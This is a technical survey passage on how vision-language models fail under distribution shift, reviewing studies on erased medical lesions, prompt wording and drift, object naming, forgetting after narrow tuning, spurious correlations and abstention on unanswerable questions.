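In that evaluation, the models then received the same images in reverse order. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 28.4% of cases on one type of scan and 22.1% on another, compared with 13.5% and 10.0% for Gemini. Most of GPT-5.4's changes were swaps between left and right, and only 2.3% of its answers became less certain. Some answers might also have changed if the question had just been repeated, but a surgeon reading one of these replies would have seen no sign that the side was in doubt.

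### Reporting a lesion that is no longer there

Removing the visual evidence and asking again is a direct way to test whether an answer depends on the image. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) did this with colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and CT and MRI scans, using the following steps.

1. Take an image in which experts have outlined a lesion, and ask a question such as "Is there a polyp?"
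2. Erase the lesion by filling its outline with matching tissue, using an image-editing program.
3. Make a control image by filling an area of the same shape elsewhere, which leaves the lesion intact.
4. Put the same question to the model for each version. The model may report the finding, deny it, refer the case to a doctor or say that the image is unusable.

The control images are needed because a model might react to any trace of editing. The main score is the share of erased images on which the model denies the finding or refers the case, minus the same share for the control images. A model that does so for 50 of 100 erased images and 10 of 100 controls scores 0.40, while a model that denies the finding in every image scores 0.

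Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when the lesion was present, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. Their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Their answers therefore depend on the image, but much less than their accuracy on real lesions suggests. The models could refer the case, but they often reported a finding instead.

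Erasing the lesion did not always erase every sign of disease, so these percentages are not error rates. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Most of those readings were outside colonoscopy. For colonoscopy, the physicians' judgments broadly support the erasures, and the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. This figure is more reliable, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the physicians read only 32 erased images in all.

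Gurram also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. It reported 9.6% of all erased lesions and 1% of erased polyps. Its training gave it an obvious advantage, but the experiment tests the mapping account better than the CLIP probe did, because it compares a model's internal features with the same model's answers. A linear probe on MedScope's internal layers separated erased from intact lesions hardly better than the model's answers did, with a difference of at most 0.028 in AUROC (the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of one erased and one intact image). MedScope's answers therefore used almost all the information that a linear probe could find.

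This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues. Before the special training, the features of the underlying model, Qwen3.5-4B, separated the images almost as well as they did afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.85 to 0.90. If that model's answers were as weakly tied to the evidence as those of the larger models, then training mainly taught it to use information already in its features, as in the speech experiment. The remaining limit was perception. MedScope still missed 15% to 20% of real lesions on unedited images, and three attempts to adapt its encoder did not help.

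MedScope also detected none of the 48 cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a new set of chest X-rays. Gurram traced the failure to the first stage of training, which included only four images of the condition, and to a later stage that made the model more reluctant to report findings. After he added patients with pneumothorax to every stage of training, the model found 53 of 100 cases in new patients, and its results on the main test did not change. For at least those 53 cases, the X-rays contained enough information to detect the condition, and the missing training examples had caused the failure.

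## Changes in the question: wording, language and kind of task

MedScope missed collapsed lungs because its training data almost never paired such X-rays with the right report. A shift in the text can cause a similar failure even when the image is familiar. For example, a photograph of a daisy is ordinary input for LLaVA, but the question "Which species is this?" may not be if its tuning examples only used the word "flower". Questions can differ from the tuning data in phrasing, language, kind of task and problem size.

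### Wording

A language model receives tokens, not letters, so a small typing error can change its input a lot. "Umbrella" might be a single token, while "umbrela" would break into fragments that never appear together in the tuning questions. A synonym probably does less harm because it consists of familiar tokens. Templates, the fixed phrasings that dataset builders attach to every question, carry a different risk, because a model can learn to treat them as signals. LLaVA-1.5 learned to answer briefly after one particular line about the answer format, which few users would think to type.

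Oh and colleagues included typing errors, synonyms and translations among their shifts, but their correlations combine these with changes to the images. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested phrasing more cleanly in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* They asked two models to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and worded the question in three ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 19.7% and 22.8%, and BLIP-2, which has had no instruction tuning, scored between 24.3% and 27.6%.

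The team concludes that wording has a limited effect. That fits the ImageNet results, but on photographs of flowers one rewording raised BLIP-2's score from 27.0% to 38.8%. When the question listed the possible answers, their order could matter even more. On Caltech101, a set of mostly everyday objects, BLIP-2 scored 53.8% with the answers in the dataset's own order and 22.3% with them shuffled. LLaVA fell from 70.5% to 62.1%. LLaVA was steadier in both tests, perhaps because instruction tuning had exposed it to more varied questions, though two models are too few to tell.

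### How prompts drift after release

Users also change how they write over time, and new users arrive with different habits. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied this drift in WildChat, a log of a million queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. The study used text-only models, so its results apply to vision-language models only by analogy.

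They tuned three base models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each tuned model with an "oracle", a model tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. The similarity scores in the table are MAUVE scores, which run from 0 to 1. Random samples from the log score 0.96.

| What differs between tuning and test | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the rival (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
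|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Region | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons that the model lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model whose answers were all slightly worse than the rival's would lose 100% of the comparisons.

Across the three rows, the similarity of the prompts does not predict the losses. User groups had the most similar prompts, yet models lost about as often there as they did across regions. One possible reason is that heavy users often send near-copies of one template, as Seegmiller and Preum found, so a rival tuned on their prompts may have been trained on almost the same questions. In the comparisons over time, the rival's tuning data also covered the earlier months, which probably reduced the difference between the two models. In those comparisons,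 both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow as more time passed between tuning and testing.

The two researchers also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of shift. Earlier prompts were more casual, such as a request for sentences containing the word "impartial". Later ones were longer and often included detailed formatting rules for the answer. The study was meant to cover only English prompts, but its example from Paris is in French, so some of the loss between regions may come from a change of language.

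### Language

LLaVA-1.5's image questions were all in English during tuning, but its language model had already learned from text in other languages, and its connector converts an image into the same vectors whatever the language of the question. The model could therefore apply what it learned in English to a question in Korean. Its reply is more likely to go wrong than its interpretation of the question, because tuning trained it to produce English after every image. It could understand the Korean question and still answer in English.

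In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues also reported scores for MMBench with its questions in Chinese. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% in English and 58.3% in Chinese, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 67.7% and 63.6%. The researchers credit part of the Chinese results to the text-only ShareGPT chats in the tuning mix, some of which are in other languages. A loss of four to six points is modest, but MMBench answers are only option letters, which are the same in both languages, so the test cannot detect a reply in the wrong language. Chinese text is also plentiful, and scores could fall further in languages with less training text.

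Tuning can also make a model worse at languages it already handles. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) studied this in translation models that take no images. Small models tuned on large datasets were the most likely to forget other languages. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, did not significantly reduce forgetting compared with full tuning. The paper also cites earlier work in which tuning a language model on some language pairs improved its translation of others, so English-only tuning does not necessarily damage a model's Korean.

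### Naming what is in the picture

CLIP chose the right name for 74.8% of ImageNet photographs from the list of 1,000. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same CLIP model to process images, wrote the right name only 22.8% of the time. On flowers, CLIP scored 76.0% and LLaVA 5.9%. On car models, CLIP scored 77.5% and LLaVA zero. Zhang and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, and none matched CLIP on ImageNet. The best of them, GPT-4, reached 60.6% when the question listed the names.

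Part of the gap comes from the form of the test, as on DomainNet, because LLaVA's reply has to contain the exact label. "A red sports car" is a sensible reply but earns nothing if the label is a make, model and year. To remove this handicap, the team computed the probability that LLaVA gives to each of the 1,000 names and took the highest as its answer. A second version also corrected for names that are probable whatever the image shows:

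score = t · p(name | image, question) + (1 − t) · p(name | question)

When t is above 1, the second term subtracts some of the probability that a name has without the image, so the model no longer picks a word such as "dog" just because it is common.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Trained on ImageNet labels? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA writes a name | 22.8 | No |
| LLaVA's most probable name | 35.3 | No |
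| The same, corrected for common names | 47.6 | No |
| CLIP picks the best-matching name | 74.8 | No |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1 | Yes |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 85.2 | Yes |
| LLaVA with only its connector tuned on ImageNet | 85.7 | Yes |

The change in scoring recovered about 25 of the 52 points between LLaVA and CLIP. The probe's 77.1% suggests that lost visual information explains little of the remaining 27, because most of what CLIP encoded is still available at the end of the language model.

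The team then counted how often each ImageNet category appears in LLaVA's training text, including the captions from its first training stage. LLaVA got 82.7% right in categories with more than 10,000 mentions and 3.0% in those with fewer than ten. The rank correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy was unrelated to these counts, which suggests that the rare categories were not simply harder to see.

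### Adding the missing data

Even with that check, the correlation could have other explanations. Category names that appear often in LLaVA's data, such as "laptop", are probably also common in the text its language model was trained on earlier. The model might write "laptop" more readily for that reason, with little influence from its image training.

An experiment that adds the missing data avoids this problem by comparing the same categories before and after the addition. When Zhang and colleagues tuned LLaVA on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images together with its original 665,000 instruction examples, its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 84.4%. In a separate run that tuned only the connector, LLaVA reached 85.7%, about the same as a classifier trained on CLIP's features. The encoder and the language model did not change in that run, so neither can have caused the earlier low accuracy.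 After tuning on ImageNet, accuracy was no longer linked to how often a category was mentioned, even though "laptop" was still a more common word than "guinea pig".

The experiment shows that the added data are enough to close the gap. It is weaker evidence that their absence was the whole cause, because the labelled images also taught the model to reply with ImageNet's exact names. The team also wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require recognising an object without naming it, such as which continent the animal in the picture comes from. Learning to write labels in the right form would not help with these questions, but adding the ImageNet data still raised LLaVA's score from 38.0% to 49.8%. The original model scored 55.9% when given the object's name, so the added data brought it about two-thirds of the way to that level.

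The missing examples can also be captions that mention the category. LLaVA tuned on such captions named the category in its own captions for 92.0% of new flower pictures and 85.4% of new car pictures. Tuning on classification questions gave 97.6% and 90.4%. Each version was tested on the kind of task it had been tuned on, so this comparison does not show that a model tuned on captions can answer classification questions.

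### Forgetting after narrow tuning

When Zhang and colleagues tuned LLaVA on ImageNet alone, without the instruction examples, its score on the multiple-choice questions fell to 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because training on new material damages abilities the model already had.

In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) tuned the original LLaVA on one image dataset at a time and tested it on the others. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and miniImageNet is a 100-category subset of ImageNet. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply matched the label. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent after three passes through the tuning data. "Both" means that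 they tuned the connector and, through LoRA, the language model.

| Tuned on | Parts tuned | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| MNIST | Connector | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| MNIST | Both | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Connector | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |

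The scores above 90% overstate the models' accuracy, because Zhai and colleagues tested on a sample of the training images. The low scores can understate what the models recognise. When asked to name the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph, a model tuned on MNIST replied, "The airplane is 8." It had recognised the airplane but completed the sentence as if the picture showed a digit, and the judge marked the reply wrong.

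The team repeated the scoring with a more lenient method, which picks the label whose text vector is closest to that of the reply. Under this method, the connector-only model tuned on MNIST scored 80.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.1% for the original LLaVA. Most of the tuned model's apparent forgetting was a change in how it phrased its replies.

Even with lenient scoring, the model tuned on CIFAR-10 with both parts changed got only 6.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 44.9% for the original. It had lost many of its more precise names. It answered "dog" for 98% of the Tibetan mastiff pictures from miniImageNet and called most aircraft carriers ships. These replies are correct but too general, so visual information was still influencing the answers.

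These experiments also include a control that the ImageNet experiment lacked. One pass of connector tuning on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 14.1% to 33.9%, although the two datasets share few categories. Practice at naming objects helps with objects outside the tuning data. One pass on miniImageNet itself gave 68.7%, partly because the test images came from the training set. Practice with the task explains some of the gain from adding classification data, and examples of the tested categories probably explain most of the rest.

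### What later models have changed

Newer models name objects much better, but most still trail CLIP-style models. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, turned four classification datasets into questions with five similar options, so models did not have to write an exact label. Qwen2-VL did best of the fifteen models they tested and came within 4.6 points of its own encoder. Molmo, which does well on general benchmarks, scored 68.4%, compared with 86.7% for its encoder.

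They also trained variants of LLaVA-1.5 to see what improves naming. LLaVA normally trains only the connector during the captioning stage, and training the language model as well improved naming by 5.5 points. Captions can therefore supply names that the instruction data lack, so a category missing from the instruction data is not necessarily new to the model.

Flaws in ImageNet's labels account for some of the reported gap between multimodal models and CLIP-type models. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had people relabel the test images for 625 of ImageNet's categories. About 38% of the images contained objects from more than one category, and 4% had no correct label. GPT-4o scored 76.4% on the old labels and 82.4% on the new ones, while SigLIP 2, a newer model of CLIP's type, went from 84.1% to 87.1%. This narrowed the gap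 from 7.7 points to 4.8. The open model Qwen3-VL was still 10.4 points behind SigLIP 2. The relabelling left out most of the animal species that only experts can tell apart, and models may have the most trouble with these.

In *From Glance to Focus* (October 2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averages 67.4% on nine fine-grained datasets, compared with 74.2% for the older SigLIP. Qwen3-VL is well behind on bird species, at 44.9% against 68.0%, but ahead on textures and scenes. On the car models where LLaVA-1.5 scored zero in another study, Qwen3-VL gets 69.4%. The two studies may score answers differently, but a difference that large must be mostly real progress.

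### Larger maps and longer routes

A problem can also get bigger while the wording of the question and the kind of task stay the same. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a player has to cross a grid to a treasure without stepping into a lake. The model replies with a list of moves, and a program checks whether they work. The team tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps, from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, so they knew the tuning distribution exactly.

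They tested two changes. One was map size, from 7×7 to 10×10. The other was the distance between start and treasure, which they define as

distance = max(rows apart, columns apart)

A treasure two rows up and one column across is at distance 2. Distances on a 6×6 map cannot exceed 5. A 10×10 map can still contain a short route like those in the tuning data, so the hardest tests combined larger maps with distances of at least 6.

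Each map was available as an image, a description in sentences, a grid of characters or a list of coordinates, so image and text could be compared directly. Some versions of the model also learned to write out reasoning steps that described each move in words, redrew the map after each move, or did both. One version reproduced A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of the squares it still has to explore.

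| Map given as | Reasoning steps | 3×3 to 6×6 (%) | Larger maps, any distance (%) | Larger maps, distance 6 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74 | 31 | 1 |
| Image | Description | 80 | 29 | 3 |
| Description | Description | 86 | 58 | 2 |
| Character grid | None | 82 | 38 | 1 |
| Character grid | Grid and description | 91 | 59 | 41 |
| Coordinates | None | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and description | 95 | 92 | 83 |
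| Coordinates | A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 |

On 10×10 maps with long distances, eleven of the fifteen tuned versions solved at most 7% of the puzzles. Good results on familiar sizes were a poor guide to performance on these maps. LatentUM, a separate system that plans from an image of the map, scored 99% on the familiar sizes and 4% on larger maps with long distances.

The exceptions were mainly the versions that wrote down coordinates as they went. Neuhaus and colleagues suspect that restating the map helps the model keep track of its progress. When the model updates the player's position after every move, each step is a small problem that looks much the same on any map. A model that only describes its moves has to keep track of the position without writing it down, and it has more chances to make a mistake on a long route.

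With the same kind of reasoning, images did worse than every text format on the familiar sizes and on larger maps with any distance. On larger maps with long distances, these versions all scored below 10%, and images were not always the worst. The shift explains only part of the fall towards zero with images. Another experiment placed the small training maps inside 10×10 grids, so that only the distance varied. With coordinates and no reasoning steps, accuracy fell from 43% at distance 5, the longest in the tuning data, to 1% at distance 6. With images, it fell from 70% at distance 2 to 3% at distance 5, still within the range of the tuning data. The main comparison has no image version that writes out coordinates, so it does not show whether that step would help with images too.

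Even the best versions had a weakness that did not show up in results by map size and distance. The A* version solved only 10% of maps of familiar size whose shortest route needs eight turns. Such maps were rare in the tuning data, but an evaluator who defined the distribution by map size would have counted them as in-distribution.

Adding the missing examples helped again. The A* version was tuned further on 1,000 maps whose shortest routes need moves in all four directions, and its accuracy on larger maps of that kind rose from 17% to 55%. Its average results on the original tests held steady or improved. The version that wrote coordinates and descriptions also improved on these maps, but it got worse on most of the original tests, much as LLaVA did after narrow tuning.

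Tuning can reduce a model's ability to handle larger problems. Before any tuning on the puzzle, the newer Qwen3.5-2B, given coordinates, solved 78% of the larger maps with long distances. After tuning on small maps with coordinates and descriptions, it solved 50%, but after tuning on A* steps, it solved 83%. The larger Qwen3.5-4B had no such loss, starting at 26% and improving with every kind of tuning.

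## Changes in how image, question and answer go together

An image and a question can each be familiar to a vision-language model while their combination is outside its training distribution, as when someone asks about a dog but the photograph shows an empty sofa. A correlation between an object and an answer in the training data may no longer hold, or the image may not contain the answer. Even simple damage to both the image and the question can have a different effect from damage to only one.

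### Damage to both inputs at once

In the paper on bottleneck tuning, Oh and colleagues altered the 90 LLaVA-Bench COCO questions in 27 ways. Nine alterations changed only the image, nine only the text, and nine both. GPT-4o judged LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers against reference answers in three runs, so the results are relative scores, not accuracies.

| Input | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.8 | – |
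| Image altered | 73.4 | 4.4 |
| Text altered | 72.2 | 5.6 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 15.5 |

The separate losses add up to 10.0 points, so altering both inputs lowered the score by 5.5 points more than the sum. The model kept 94.3% of its score with altered images and 92.8% with altered text. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 87.6% with both altered, or 68.1 points, which is more than it actually kept. The team also trained four other versions of the model, including two with its own method, and the joint loss exceeded the sum in every one. The version trained with LoRA lost 3.0 points from altered images, 10.7 from altered text and 33.7 from both.

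A likely explanation is that each input can make up for damage to the other. If the question is "What colour is the umbrela?" and the photograph clearly shows an umbrella, the model can work out the intended word. If the photograph is blurred but the question is intact, the word "umbrella" suggests what a blurred shape is. When both are damaged, the model has neither aid. Another possibility is that a model tolerates a certain amount of damage and fails beyond it. The judge may also contribute by deducting little for a missing detail and a lot for an answer about the wrong object.

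The average joint loss also depends on which changes are combined. Nine image changes and nine text changes can form 81 pairs, but the joint set has only nine alterations. If each change appeared in exactly one pair and the image and text losses added up, the average joint loss would be 10.0 points. If the joint set used the harsher changes more often, that would explain some of the extra 5.5 points.

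On average, this mix of alterations did more harm together, but the average does not show which combinations were responsible. It could come from nine scores near 62, or from six scores of 73 and three of 41. It also weights every alteration equally, although users probably make typing errors far more often than they take photos through frost.

Relative scores are not a good way to compare different sets of questions. The same model scored 51.6 on LLaVA-Bench Wild and 156.9 on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder, another set of real user requests. Weaker reference answers in the second set are a more plausible reason for the gap than the model being three times as good on it.

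### How a co-occurrence becomes a shortcut

When a photograph is blurred, the question still applies and the right answer is usually the same. Spurious correlations cause a different problem. If umbrellas mostly appeared with rain in the training data, a model asked "What is the weather like?" may answer "rainy" for a photograph of a person holding an umbrella on a sunny street.

Suppose the tuning data contain 100 photographs of people with umbrellas, each paired with a question about the weather. The right answer is "rainy" for 90 of them and "sunny" for 10. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. If it learns to give "rainy" a probability of 0.9 whenever there is an umbrella, its average loss falls to 0.325 without it using the sky at all. To reduce the loss further, it has to learn about cues such as shadows and wet pavements, but only the ten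 sunny examples have a high loss under the umbrella shortcut.

Always choosing "rainy" is right for 90 of these 100 photographs. In a hot town where people carry umbrellas for shade, 80 of 100 such photographs might show sunshine, and the same rule would be right for only 20. Umbrellas and sunshine occur together more often in the hot town, but the right answer to any particular photograph is the same in both places, so the last term of Theorem 4.6, which measures changes in the right answer to a query, would be zero.

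The umbrella is still evidence of rain. A model that ignored it would do worse on data where umbrellas usually appear with rain, unless it had learned to infer the weather from the rest of the picture.

### Building a test from a model's errors

Searching web-scale training data for every such regularity is impractical, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) works back from errors to the regularities behind them.

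1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o then assessed whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and suggested the misleading feature. It accepted 1,717 cases, and human reviewers kept 194 of them.
3. For each case, a language model wrote two scene descriptions with the same right answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. For the umbrella, both scenes are sunny.
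4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The team kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 cases. Each has its original question and ten synthetic pictures with the misleading feature, which makes 1,364 questions in all.

The last step is the strongest part of the design because the two sets of pictures are meant to differ only in the suspected feature. But each set has only ten pictures, so a 30-point difference can arise by chance. A model that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of picture would show a difference that large in about 11% of cases, and only one of the three models had to show it.

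The team tested fifteen models, including the seven below. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original cases (%) | Synthetic pictures (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
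| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All fifteen models did worse than guessing on the original cases, which suggests that they tended to choose a particular wrong answer. But the selection exaggerates the problem, because the cases were all questions GPT-4o had already got wrong. Its score of 15.3% therefore cannot be compared with the others, and models that make similar mistakes are also at a disadvantage. The synthetic pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and the best models scored only about 50% on them.

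Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between these cases and the ordinary questions to the misleading features. But the ordinary questions are about other subjects, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. The main results leave out the matched pictures without these features, which would be a better comparison.

It is also unclear how many of the errors come from co-occurrence in training. In 33.1% of the cases, the error involves objects that usually go together, as when a model says that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. In another 37.1%, the most prominent thing in the picture distracts the model. For example, a model asked about someone sitting in the corner may answer based on a figure jumping in the centre. This kind of error could happen without any regularity in the training data. The team did not count how often the features and the wrong answers occur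 together in any model's training data, so the test shows that the features mislead the models but not where the models learned to rely on them.

### Training a model to resist shortcuts

The models did better on the original cases when the prompt told them to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9% and Llama-3.2-11B from 35.5% to 50.0%, and neither lost more than two points on ordinary questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less on the original cases and did not help Llama.

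The team then fine-tuned two models and tested them on types of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. The table gives their percent accuracy on the held-out original cases and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-11B, held-out cases | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, held-out cases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
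| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original cases | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

A fifth of the 124 cases is only about 25, so one answer changes a score by four points, but the gains are still large. The synthetic set has ten pictures for every original, so its advantage may come partly from its size.

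Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill for ignoring distractions and using the whole scene. They interpret the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that models usually depend on shortcuts to answer them. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to reject the obvious answer because it was wrong in every one of these examples. That habit would carry over to new cases but would fail on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right and where Llama lost 16.6 points.

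Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data should discourage the habit of rejecting the obvious answer. With the mixed data, Llama recovered almost half of that loss and still scored 71.2% on the held-out cases, so it probably learned more than this habit.

### Objects that usually appear together

Co-occurrence can also cause hallucination. Suppose a photograph shows a table set with plates and glasses but no forks. Forks appear alongside plates in most photographs of set tables, so a model may answer "yes" to "Is there a fork?" or mention forks in a description without being asked. The adversarial part of the POPE benchmark tests for this with questions about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

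A model that relies on which objects usually appear together would tend to report an expected object that is absent, such as a fork, and miss an unexpected one that is present, such as a bottle on a railway track. OODBench found that models often miss objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene. A test that measures only one of these errors can mislead, since a model that always answers "no" would never report an absent object.

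### Questions the image cannot answer

When a question wrongly assumes that there is a dog in a photograph, the model should say that there isn't one. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of over 41,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of shift. In five of them, the image cannot support an answer and the model should abstain. In the other three, the question is misleading or partly unanswerable, but the image contains enough for a useful answer, so a model cannot do well by declining everything.

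The scores below are for open-ended questions, out of 100. For unanswerable questions, the score averages the share the model declined to answer and the judged quality of its reasons. For the others, it averages accuracy and the judged quality of the answer.

| Type | Example | Right response | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "What is written on the sign?", when the sign is too blurred to read | Abstain | 3.3 | 55.3 | 79.3 |
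| False premise | "What is the dog holding?", when there is no dog | Abstain | 5.8 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Unclear space or physics | "Which cup is behind the plate?", when the depth is unclear | Abstain | 5.8 | 28.5 | 39.5 |
| Unclear logic or symbols | The next figure in a pattern with too few examples | Abstain | 14.8 | 35.0 | 58.0 |
| Missing background | The meaning of a gesture from an unknown culture | Abstain | 8.0 | 49.0 | 80.0 |
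| Misleading premise | What is at the centre of "this painting by Picasso", when the image is a photograph | Answer | 28.0 | 83.3 | 74.3 |
| Partly answerable | What a person is doing and what the weather is like, when only the person is visible | Answer the first part | 11.0 | 58.0 | 67.5 |
| Mismatched context | What is on the table "at this formal dinner event", when the image shows a beach | Answer | 55.3 | 87.8 | 78.0 |

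LLaVA-1.5 rarely abstained. On yes/no questions, it declined to answer 2% of the questions in two of the five unanswerable types and none in the other three. This fits its tuning data, since the LLaVA team kept only conversation questions with definite answers. But it also did badly on the answerable types, so an unfamiliar pairing of image and question is not its only problem.

Newer models do much better, but larger ones don't always beat smaller ones. Qwen3-VL-30B scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter version on all five types of unanswerable question when the questions were open-ended. Question format also has a large effect. On questions about unclear space or physics, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 15.8 with yes/no questions, 28.5 with open-ended ones and 71.5 with multiple choice, perhaps because listing the options makes it easier for the model to detect that none of them can be confirmed.

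The results may be less precise than 41,000 pairs would suggest. Nearly all the published refusal rates on yes/no questions are even percentages, as they would be if each type had 50 questions. With that sample size, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about seven points. The question selection may also favour some models. GPT-4o and o1 helped write the questions, and the team kept a question only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether it was answerable. All three were among the eighteen models tested, and o1 had the best overall results of the closed models on unanswerable questions.

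### The price of learning to abstain

A prompt that encouraged refusal improved Qwen3-VL-8B's results on unanswerable questions but worsened its results on answerable ones. Zhu and colleagues got a better balance by asking the model to reason step by step, possibly because this separates a false premise from the part of the question that can be answered from the image.

They also trained three models further using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. MMStar is a general benchmark whose questions are designed to require the image.

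| Model | Further training | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Quality of reasons for abstaining | MMStar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 76.0 | 14.5 | 64.2 |
| | Supervised | 90.0 | 27.0 | 59.0 |
| | Preference | 79.5 | 20.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 82.0 | 43.0 | 65.1 |
| | Supervised | 84.0 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| | Preference | 80.5 | 44.5 | 63.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | None | 82.0 | 27.5 | 60.8 |
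| | Supervised | 80.0 | 41.0 | 56.4 |
| | Preference | 81.5 | 31.0 | 58.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the larger improvement in abstention but also the larger loss on MMStar, about four to five points. Accuracy on MMOOC's answerable questions fell by at most two points and in one case rose by 14, so the models did not simply start declining everything. The loss on MMStar might come from over-refusal on ordinary questions or from the kind of forgetting seen after LLaVA's narrow tuning, but the scores are not enough to tell these causes apart.

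In another test, the models received unanswerable questions without any image. Gemma-4-26B declined 92% of them, o1 78%, LLaVA-1.5 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. Zhu and colleagues caution that the wording may reveal that some questions are unanswerable, or that some models may be generally cautious. But abstaining is also the right response to almost any question about a missing image. Testing the models on the answerable questions without images would help show whether they react to wording, because a model that does should decline fewer of those.

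### Which tasks need the image

Removing the image shows how much a model's accuracy depends on it, but not whether the image is informative alone or only together with the question. Partial information decomposition separates these cases. *How Vision Becomes Language* gives the formula, which splits the mutual information between the two inputs and the answer into four parts:

I(image, text; answer) = R + U_image + U_text + S

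R is redundant information, which either input provides without the other. Each U is unique information, which only one of the inputs provides. S is synergy, the information available only from the two together. Suppose half the pictures show a dog and half a cat, and the question is equally often "Is it a dog?" or "Is it a cat?" The picture alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and so does the question alone. Together they determine the answer, so all the information is synergy. By contrast, "What colour is a ripe banana?" can be answered from the text alone.

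Once the text is known, the image adds U_image + S of information about the answer. If this sum is small, changing the image should have little effect on the answers. The answer here is whatever the model outputs, right or wrong, so the decomposition describes how a model uses its inputs, not how accurate it is.

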